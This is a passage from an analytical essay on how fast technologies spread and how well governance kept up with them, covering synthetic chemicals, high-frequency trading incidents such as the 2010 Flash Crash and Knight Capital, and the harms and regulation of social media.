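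Emily Bernhardt, Emma Rosi and Mark Gessner compared trends in synthetic chemicals since the 1970s with other global changes and found that chemicals were increasing at least as fast as carbon dioxide emissions and nutrient pollution. Ecologists were paying them little attention. Less than 1% of articles in leading ecology journals and 0.01% of relevant grants from the US National Science Foundation dealt with synthetic chemicals, according to *Synthetic chemicals*, a press release from the Cary Institute, Rosi's employer.

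The data do not fully support the conclusion. The researchers used the value of global trade to estimate the quantity of chemicals, and they did not report how much reached the environment, as AlterNet (2017) notes. The value of trade can grow because prices rise or because countries import more of what they once made at home. The share of ecology papers is also a poor measure of the capacity to assess chemicals, since toxicologists and regulators do most of that work and publish elsewhere.

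In 2022 Linn Persson and thirteen colleagues went further, arguing that humanity had crossed a "planetary boundary", a limit beyond which it risks destabilising the natural systems it depends on, because companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than societies could assess and monitor them. One of the group, Patricia Villarrubia-Gómez, said that chemical production had grown 50-fold since 1950 and would triple by 2050 (Stockholm Resilience Centre's *PLANETARY BOUNDARIES* (2022)). That is average growth of 5.6% a year up to 2022 and about 4% a year after that. American railways grew faster than this in their early decades, so the total is alarming mainly because growth has continued for so long.

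Kunnas objected that the group had found a limit of society rather than of the planet. A shortage of safety assessments shows how little regulators know, but doesn't show how much damage chemicals are doing. In *Response to Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”*, Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) agreed that they had not shown where a numerical boundary lay. They defended their conclusion as a precaution, since the harm might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure it. CFCs and PFAS show that this fear is reasonable, but the argument is about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't measure harm.

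Later attempts to set a number made the difficulty clearer. In 2023 another group set the safe level of inadequately assessed substances at zero. Jahnke and colleagues, who include six of Persson's original co-authors, call this limit unattainable and of little practical use, because societies depend on many of these substances and the limit does not show which are most dangerous. They propose measuring production, accumulation in the environment and harm to ecosystems separately. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* proposes a boundary for PFAS alone, on the grounds that a single boundary for all new substances is impossible to calculate.

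Counts of chemicals can also mislead. Chemists know of about 200 million substances, but many have only existed in amounts under a gram (*Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries*). Bernhardt's figure of 80,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States is close to the number on the EPA's official list, but the agency found in 2019 that fewer than half of those were still in use.

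Chemical assessments are nevertheless in short supply. In June 2023 the EU's chemicals agency had yet to decide what to do about 4,713 of the 7,358 substances registered at between 1 and 100 tonnes a year. It checked safety files covering 274 substances that year. At that rate it would need about 17 years to check the undecided ones, although it can also screen chemicals in groups.

Much of the American backlog of untested chemicals comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let companies go on selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. Before the EPA could order tests, it had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without tests. In forty years it required testing for only about 200 of the 62,000, a rate at which testing the rest would take more than 12,000 years. It restricted five, and in 1991 a court overturned most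 of its ban on one of those, asbestos. New chemicals added about 600 a year to the EPA's list, so nearly three-quarters of the list dates from before the Act took effect. Congress did not order a systematic review of the old chemicals until 2016.

Chemical production does therefore outpace assessment, but the pace of invention is only part of the reason. Assessment is slow because governments have paid for little of it, exempted old products and allowed companies to keep data secret. Kunnas notes that the identities of about a third of registered chemicals are confidential or ambiguously described.

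In June 2025 governments set up a UN science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which researchers had requested in appeals such as *One planet*. Like the UN's climate panel, it will assess evidence but cannot regulate. Such a panel might have helped with CFCs, where the science was missing, but it would have helped less with PFAS, because it cannot make companies hand over their files.

### Scoring the five chemicals

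The growth durations are approximate. The figure for chlorine is the time its use took to spread between the main armies on the Western Front. Thalidomide was on sale for only four years before Grünenthal withdrew it, and most of the growth in West German sales took about two years. The figure for PFAS is the least certain, because manufacturers have not published a full yearly series. It covers only PFOS and PFOA, between their first sales in about 1950 and 3M's announcement in 2000, and could be wrong by ten years or more.

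| Chemical | Growth duration | Did contemporaries warn about speed? | Type of failure | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine as a weapon | Less than 1 year | No, they had warned about gas itself | Neglect | 2 |
| Leaded petrol | About 10 years | Yes | Neglect | 3 |
| CFCs | 18 years | No, they warned mainly about persistence | Overrun | 3 |
| Thalidomide | About 2 years | No, they warned about nerve damage | Overrun | 2 |
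| PFAS | About 30 years | No, they warned about persistence and toxicity | Neglect | 3 |

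## High-frequency trading, 2005 to today

A serious mistake in high-frequency trading is obvious within minutes, unlike the harm from PFAS, which stayed hidden for decades. But the computers trade too fast for anyone to step in between trades.

High-frequency trading has no exact definition. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, listed its usual features in the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The firms that do it trade with their own money, use extremely fast programs, hold what they buy only briefly, cancel many of their orders and end the day owning almost no stock.

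### Why microseconds pay

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the best offer to buy is at $20.00 and the best offer to sell is at $20.01. Someone in a hurry buys at the higher price or sells at the lower one, and a trader whose offers on both sides are accepted earns the one-cent difference. Offers with better prices trade first, and most exchanges fill equal offers in the order they arrived, so a faster trader gets nearer the front of the queue.

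Many high-frequency firms make money this way, and the SEC noted that they may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second. They cancel because offers go out of date. If news makes the share worth $20.03, anyone still offering 1,000 shares at $20.01 is selling them for $20 too little. The seller rushes to cancel while other firms rush to buy, which traders call sniping. Whoever's message arrives first gets the $20, even if it leads by only a microsecond, a millionth of a second.

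Distance matters at these speeds. Larry Tabb, who ran the consultancy TABB Group, told senators that light takes about a millisecond to travel 100 miles through optical fibre, and that the New York Stock Exchange's data centre is about 41 miles from Nasdaq's (Tabb (2012), in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate*). News of a price change at one therefore takes about 0.4 milliseconds to reach the other. Firms rent space beside an exchange's computers to avoid even smaller delays.

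### Growth and early warnings

Regulation helped create the demand for speed. SEC rules that took effect in 2007 required orders to go to whichever exchange showed the best price, which forced the New York Stock Exchange to compete. Its average execution time fell from about 11 seconds around 2005 to under a millisecond by 2012, according to Tabb. The rules came first and the fast firms grew under them, contrary to the usual picture of law trailing behind technology.

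*Understanding High Frequency Trading* reproduces TABB Group's estimates of how much American share trading high-frequency firms accounted for. The figure rose from 21% in 2005 to 35% in 2007, 52% in 2008 and a peak of 61% in 2009, then fell to 51% by 2012. With a ceiling of 61%, a logistic curve through the 2005 and 2008 figures has a steepness of 0.80 and a growth duration of 5.5 years. With a ceiling of 56%, the average for 2009 to 2012, the duration is just over four years.

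The estimates are rough, and nobody had agreed on which firms to count. *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reports a July 2009 TABB Group estimate that the share was up to 73%, compared with 30% in 2005. Brattle's *High-Frequency Trading* (2011) gives over 70%. The growth was fast on any of these figures.

In 2009, critics complained mostly that high-frequency trading put slower investors at an unfair disadvantage. In January 2010 the SEC asked whether many firms using similar strategies might all lose money at once and cause large price swings, though it also observed that share trading had run smoothly through the 2008 financial crisis. Two months later, the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, published *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). In it, Carol Clark wrote of trading programs' errors that "we likely have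 not yet seen the full breadth, magnitude, and speed" they could reach, as quoted in Benefits Canada. Her warning was specifically about speed, and it proved right within two months.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published the official account that October. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash*. Traders were already nervous that afternoon.

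| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. CME's computers pause trading for five seconds |
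| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it started |

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

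The selling program was badly designed. It was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At the average volume of the three days before, about 5,900 contracts a minute, it would have sold about 530 a minute and taken some 140 minutes to sell all 75,000. It finished in about 20 minutes because volume had soared. Fast firms added to the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program sold faster in response.

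CME rejected the emphasis on this one seller. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, it said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The first figure compares twenty minutes of selling with a whole day's trading, and the second is roughly the share of volume the program was set to target. CME was also defending its own market, but it was right that prices were falling before the program started.

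The disruption was worse for shares than for futures. Traders bought the cheap E-mini and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, where many automated firms had stopped trading. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers far from the market price that dealers posted because they had to quote something. Accenture, a large consulting firm, briefly traded at one cent a share.

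### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had the regulator's records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 did 34% of the trading before the crash and 29% on the day itself, but never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once. Together with the slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000. They didn't try to absorb the order for 75,000 contracts, which was too large for them.

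Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how the accounts' holdings moved with prices. High-frequency firms' holdings followed much the same pattern during the fall as on the previous days, when these firms had also traded just ahead of price changes. They did 34% of the buying from standing offers in normal conditions, but 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise, which is consistent with sniping.

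This makes it unlikely that the 16 accounts started the fall, but they may well have deepened it. Shortly before the pause, as prices dropped sharply, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought on the way down. A sale of that size has little effect when the order book is full, but by 2:45:28 there were offers to buy only about 1,000 contracts. The study does not establish whether the selling caused the drop, because falling prices also lead firms to sell.

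The official account of the 2010 flash crash missed Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing and cancelling large fake sell orders, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Prices recovered within half an hour, but regulators took another five years to work out who had done what.

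### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, updated the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked (Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*). On 1 August, certain orders set off old code on that server. The old code should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had moved the part that tracked how much had been filled years earlier and never retested the code, so the server kept sending orders.

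While trying to fill 212 small orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, as Courthouse News reports, and lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

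The speed of trading explains the size of Knight's loss better than it explains the mistake. According to the SEC, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff had 45 minutes to react once trading began, and during that time engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then ran the old code too, which made the problem worse.

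An SEC rule already required brokers to block erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under it.

### A mistyped order in May 2022

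On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's checks blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to a trading program, according to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. Portfolio Adviser reports that the program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and that some European share indices dropped briefly. Two regulators fined Citigroup a total of more than £60 million (Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024)).

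The program sold less than 1% of what it received because it was designed to sell slowly, over the rest of the day, which gave a person time to notice. The 2010 program had no such limit on how fast it sold.

### Automatic controls

An order now passes several controls, most of which regulators added or tightened after 2010.

The broker's computer checks each order before sending it. After Knight Capital's trading failure, the Chicago Fed suggested further limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, how large a position it can build in a day and how much it can lose, along with a "kill switch" to stop all trading (FindKnowDo's *Chicago Fed Letter*). Each check takes time, and some brokers advertised how quickly they did theirs, so the Chicago Fed (2012) also worried that competition would lead brokers to check less.

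The exchange can then pause trading. CME's system, already in place in 2010, checked whether the next trades would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a per cent, and if so stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. CME has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the fall did stop at the pause. CME has used similar pauses since. One evening in December 2018 it paused trading several times for ten seconds each, accepting orders with a price limit and rejecting those without one (investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018)).

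Individual shares had no such protection in May 2010. The SEC's chair told senators on 20 May that the regulator was already arranging trading pauses with the exchanges (Schapiro (2010)), and they began in June. If an S&P 500 share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes. The rule was flawed because it took effect only after a bad trade had happened, and a single typing error could set off a halt.

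In 2013 exchanges began replacing these halts with limit-up limit-down bands. A computer works out a share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, usually 5% either side for large companies. Nobody can trade the share outside that band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes the market until the next day.

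Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards. They cancelled nearly 21,000 from the Flash Crash, all at prices at least 60% away from the earlier price, but they chose that cutoff only after the event. A sale at 59% below the earlier price stood. CME asked for uniform rules fixed in advance and an end to stub quotes, and the SEC adopted both within months. When Knight's trading software failed two years later, exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks under the new rules, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

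The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump, 38 miles of coiled fibre that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds while the exchange's computers update their prices. This makes sniping harder, but it would not help much against a runaway program, because a person needs about a fifth of a second to react, nearly 600 times as long as the delay.

### August 2015, March 2020 and April 2025

The new controls worked badly in their first big test. On 24 August 2015, after a slump in China, American shares plunged at the opening, and the bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and normally trade close to the value of those shares. Because some of the underlying shares were halted or not yet open, traders could not tell what a fund was worth and stayed away. A few large funds briefly fell by more than a third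 while their holdings fell far less. The halts limited each fall but also spread the confusion. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts.

Circuit breakers did better in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted the whole market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Shares kept falling until the 23rd, but investors had good reason to sell, and a circuit breaker can only give people time to think. In April 2025, after the United States announced large tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% one day and 6.0% the next without reaching the 7% threshold. The following Monday, a false report that the tariffs would be postponed sent prices sharply up and then down again within minutes. No control stopped that swing, which was over before most people had heard of it.

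### The cost of the race

Sniping, unlike crashes, goes on every day, and firms spend heavily on speed to win at it. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that a flaw in the design of exchanges causes this race. They compared the E-mini with a fund that tracks the same index and found that gaps between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed, so each firm had to go on spending just to keep up with the others.

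Measuring the whole cost was hard because ordinary market data record only the winner of a race. The London Stock Exchange let researchers see the losing messages too, giving them 2.2 billion messages from 43 days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Shares in a FTSE 100 company, one of Britain's largest, had about one race a minute. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that a race typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. A human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long. They also found that races made up about 20% of trading volume.

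The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price step. Together, the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they traded, or £5 on every £100,000. Extrapolating from one exchange to the world's stock markets gives a total of about $5 billion a year (Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*). Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

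Investors have gained from automation too. *What do we know about high-frequency trading?* (Jones, 2013), a review of the research, concludes that trading became cheaper and easier as high-frequency firms grew, and that the best studies, which look at changes in market rules, suggest the link is causal. The benefits went mainly to people trading shares in large companies. Tabb warned that fast firms ignored small companies, whose shares had become harder to trade.

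Investors could keep most of the benefit without the race for speed. Budish and co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at one price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would make no difference. The SEC had already asked about matching orders once a second in January 2010. Continuous trading remains the norm, and exchanges have little reason to change it because they earn money by selling fast connections. This resembles the neglect of railway brakes, though on a much smaller scale and without any deaths.

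### Design and luck

The losses stayed small partly by design. CME's pause was already in place before the crash and worked as fast as the trading programs. Share trades took three business days to settle in 2010, so exchanges could cancel them before any money changed hands, whereas nobody could cancel the release of lead or CFCs. High-frequency firms also hold small positions, so they couldn't cushion the market against the big seller, but they had less to lose.

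Luck also helped. The Flash Crash came more than an hour before the market closed. If it had come at 3:55 p.m., it could have distorted the closing prices that funds use to value their holdings and lenders use to decide whether to demand more collateral. Knight's purchases and sales happened to be nearly equal, so a 10% fall in the whole market would have cost it only about $35 million more. If all its trades had been purchases, the same fall would have cost $665 million. Investors rescued Knight within days with $400 million, which they might not have done in a bad week. The Citigroup order happened to go to a program that traded slowly, which limited the damage.

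No crash on this scale has hit several markets at once when prices also had good reason to fall, so it is unclear how well the controls would work in one. American share trades now settle in one day, which leaves less time to cancel them. But regulators learned quickly. The first trading halts for single shares came about six weeks after the Flash Crash, compared with more than thirty years for railway signals. The harm was visible to everyone, and the people who lost money included large investors whom regulators listened to.

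### Scoring high-frequency trading

Existing controls did not prevent the Flash Crash, a nationwide market breakdown, so it scores 1. The fall in share prices does not count as a loss because it reversed within the day. Knight's $460 million loss was about 0.003% of a year's American output. The speed race has cost more, but even $5 billion a year for twenty years, all charged to the United States, would total about 0.6% of the country's 2015 output, which is still a score of 1.

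High-frequency trading had a growth duration of about 5.5 years. Contemporaries warned about its speed, and the kind of errors they feared did follow. Governance did not fail, and the case scores 1 for severity.

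## Social media, 2004 to today

Billions of people have used social media for more than a decade, but its harm is much harder to measure than a trading firm's losses, and researchers still disagree about how large it is.

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004 and opened it to the public in September 2006. TikTok, a Chinese-owned app for short videos, launched outside China in 2017. The user counts below come from the companies, and the American share comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

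| Year | Facebook, monthly users | TikTok, monthly users outside China | US adults using any social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6 million | – | 7% |
| 2010 | 608 million | – | 46% |
| 2015 | 1.59 billion | – | 65% |
| 2018 | 2.32 billion | 271 million | 69% |
| 2019 | 2.50 billion | 508 million | 72% |
| 2021 | 2.91 billion | 1 billion | 72% |
| 2023 | 3.07 billion | – | – |

The American share levelled off at about 72%. It reached a tenth of that level (7%) in 2005 and nine-tenths (65%) in 2015, so the growth duration was about ten years. Facebook's worldwide growth duration was similar, at 11 years, if 3.07 billion users is close to the ceiling. Facebook passed a tenth of that number in late 2009 and nine-tenths in late 2020. TikTok grew faster, but its ceiling is uncertain. A logistic curve through its 2018 and 2021 figures gives a duration of about four years if the ceiling is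 1.2 billion users and six and a half if it is 2 billion.

Early critics did worry about speed but, like the telegraph's critics, they mostly meant the speed of the messages, not how quickly people were signing up. In 2009 the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield told the House of Lords that a childhood of instant responses on screens might accustom the brain to working at that pace. In 2013 the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks warned of "digital wildfires", false rumours that would do damage before anyone could correct them.

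### Myanmar

Facebook spread extremely quickly in Myanmar. Under military rule a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars, and at times well over a thousand, but in 2014 two foreign phone companies began selling them for about $1.50. Only about 1% of the population used the internet in 2011. By 2018 Facebook had 18 to 20 million users in a country of about 53 million. Many had never used any other website, and the government had censored newspapers before publication until 2012, so most people had little practice judging what they read.

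In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began killing and expelling the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed the refugees and estimated that at least 6,700 people had died violently in the first month. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It found that Facebook had been useful for spreading hatred and called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

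The company had several years' notice, and a Reuters investigation in August 2018 reconstructed most of the warnings. This is therefore a less clear case of overrun than it seems, even though a whole country came online in a few years and the violence followed almost at once.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary maker, warns a senior Facebook executive about hate speech against Muslims |
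| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher working in Myanmar, describes dehumanising posts to Facebook staff on a call |
| July 2014 | A false rape accusation spreads on Facebook and sets off riots in Mandalay, in which two people die |
| Early 2015 | Facebook has two Burmese speakers reviewing posts |
| May 2015 | David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, warns staff at headquarters that Facebook could become what radio had been in Rwanda |

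Facebook responded by supporting a local campaign against hate speech and translating its rules into Burmese, which took more than a year. It still had too few people who could read Burmese posts, and its software could not make up for the shortage. Reuters found that the site's translation tool had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow.

Hiring more Burmese-speaking reviewers would have been cheap and could have been quick. A hundred reviewers at $50,000 a year each, a generous assumption, would have cost $5 million a year, or 0.04% of Facebook's 2014 revenue. By mid-2018, under scrutiny from the world's press, the company had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers, most of them working for a contractor in Malaysia. By the end of the year it had about 100.

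Neglect describes this case better than overrun, although the dating rule points to overrun. The danger was public after the Mandalay riots of July 2014, so the cutoff is July 2019, and the killing came two years before that. But Facebook did not need five years to respond, because it could have hired people. As with PFAS, a company knew of the danger and could have acted on it.

It is much less certain how many lives a better-run Facebook would have saved. The army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, before Facebook existed. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that as many as 700 military staff had worked on a covert propaganda campaign on the site, often through pages about pop stars and other harmless subjects. Ordinary reviewers might have missed much of it. Nobody has estimated Facebook's effect in Myanmar as Yanagizawa-Drott did for radio in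 Rwanda. The UN mission itself said the extent of Facebook's effect on the violence still needed independent study.

### Young people's mental health

About 12% of American girls aged 12 to 17 had an episode of major depression in 2010, and about 29% did in 2021, according to a federal survey. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main cause. He says they reduced sleep and time with friends, broke up children's attention and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison with others. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, wrote in a *Nature* review of the book that researchers had looked hard for effects of that size and found small, mixed or no associations. She added that troubled teenagers may use social media more because they are troubled.

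The best evidence that Facebook itself did harm comes from its first two years, when it opened to one group of colleges after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined a long-running health survey of American students with the dates when 775 colleges got access. They compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Students' mental health got worse by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect earlier research had found for losing a job. The students were adults, though, and the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed, no "like" button and no phone app.

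Experiments avoid the problem that unhappy people may choose to use social media more. Hunt Allcott and co-authors (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. These users gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better well-being. Allcott and a larger team repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election and found smaller benefits. However, participants knew they had deactivated their accounts, so those who expected to feel better may have said they did.

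Several large studies find less harm. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of ways, so that no single choice of method could determine the answer. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) tested whether well-being fell in countries as Facebook spread. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments on reducing social media use.

| Study | Design | Result |
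|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | Staggered arrival at colleges, 2004–06 | Mental health worse by 0.085 standard deviations |
| Allcott and co-authors, 2020 | Random deactivation for four weeks | Well-being better by 0.09 |
| Allcott and larger team | Random deactivation for six weeks | Emotional state better by 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) |
| Orben and Przybylski | Surveys of teenagers in Britain and the US | Use of digital technology accounts for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being |
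| Vuorre and Przybylski | 72 countries, 2008–19 | No sign that Facebook's spread reduced well-being |
| Ferguson | 27 experiments combined | About 0.09, not clearly different from zero |

These results differ less than the argument about them suggests. If mental health follows a bell curve and everyone's gets worse by 0.085 standard deviations, the share of girls past a given threshold rises from 12% to nearly 14%. Odgers can fairly call that effect small, because each girl's odds change little, and Haidt can fairly call it important, because across a country it adds up to hundreds of thousands of people. But it would account for only about two of the 17 percentage points by which depression rose. Braghieri and co-authors are less cautious and estimate that social media could explain about a quarter of the rise in severe depression among college students, which would still leave most of the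 rise to other causes.

Haidt has two good replies. First, studies of all screen time, such as Orben and Przybylski's, combine social media with television and games, and girls with boys. The association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Second, experiments on individuals miss effects on the group. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are all still online, whereas in 2009 they might have met in person. The college study partly addresses the second point because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, and the study's estimated effect was no larger than that of the first deactivation experiment. But nobody has run a similar test on 13-year-olds with phones.

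Timing doesn't establish the cause either. Haidt notes that teenage depression began to rise in several English-speaking countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones spread and while unemployment was falling. Odgers replies that other countries with just as many phones saw no comparable rise in suicide, and that American teenagers also faced gun violence, the opioid epidemic and the aftermath of the financial crisis. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. The evidence best fits a modest harm to many young people and a serious one to some, and falls well short of showing that social media caused most of the decline in their mental health.

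### Feeds and polarisation

A third fear is that social media divides voters by showing them whatever makes them angry or confirms what they already think. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months. Each test involved more than 20,000 people, and the main results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

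One team replaced the ranked feed, where software picks the posts most likely to hold a user's attention, with a chronological one. People spent less time on the sites and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed. Another team removed posts that friends had reshared. Users then saw less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised. A separate experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no change in eight measures of attitudes. It was large enough to rule out effects above about 0.12 standard deviations.

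In the experiments, these three changes to the feed made little difference over three months. The experiments cannot show what 15 years of social media did to a country, because they did not change the participants' friends, newspapers or politicians. Critics pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the study had less misinformation than usual.

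Other studies do find effects. People who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment became less polarised on policy by 0.16 standard deviations, though they also followed the news less. In 2024 researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter. After ten days the users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. But American polarisation had been growing since well before Facebook, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among older Americans, who used the internet least.

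### Australia's minimum age

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to enforce a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law requires ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts. It does not penalize children or their parents.

By the middle of that month, companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and they blocked another 300,000 by March 2026, according to dig.watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or abandoned.

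Surveys of the children themselves show a much smaller change. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned 803 children and their parents just before the law took effect and again three months later, and published the results in *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
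| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Used it without their parents knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The ten-point fall in account ownership means that only about 200,000 fewer children had an account. Most of those who kept one had little need to deceive the platform. Half said that the platform had not yet asked their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. In some cases, companies let a child repeat the same age check until they passed, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026).

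Independent studies have produced similar results. A University of Newcastle team followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). A July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 found that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024 (Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026)). The sample was small and the two groups contained different people, but the result matches those of the larger surveys.

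Most children in the regulator's survey also reported little or no change in their well-being. This isn't evidence against Haidt, because if the law took accounts away from 10% of children, and losing an account improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the average child would gain only about 0.01 standard deviations. The margin of error in a survey of 803 children is several times larger than that. The change in children's beliefs is more promising, because Haidt's argument for a legal age limit is that no child wants to be the only one offline. But public debate about the law, rather than the law itself, may have caused that change.

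The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, about US$34.5 million, which Meta earns in about an hour and a half. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double it (Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026)). By October the regulator was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026)). In November the High Court heard separate challenges from a rights group and the online forum Reddit, which both argue that the law restricts political communication (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

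### European fines and American juries

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its Digital Services Act requires the biggest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta. Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened a case on TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling and automatic play broke the law. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for matters unrelated to addiction, such as misleading "verified" badges.

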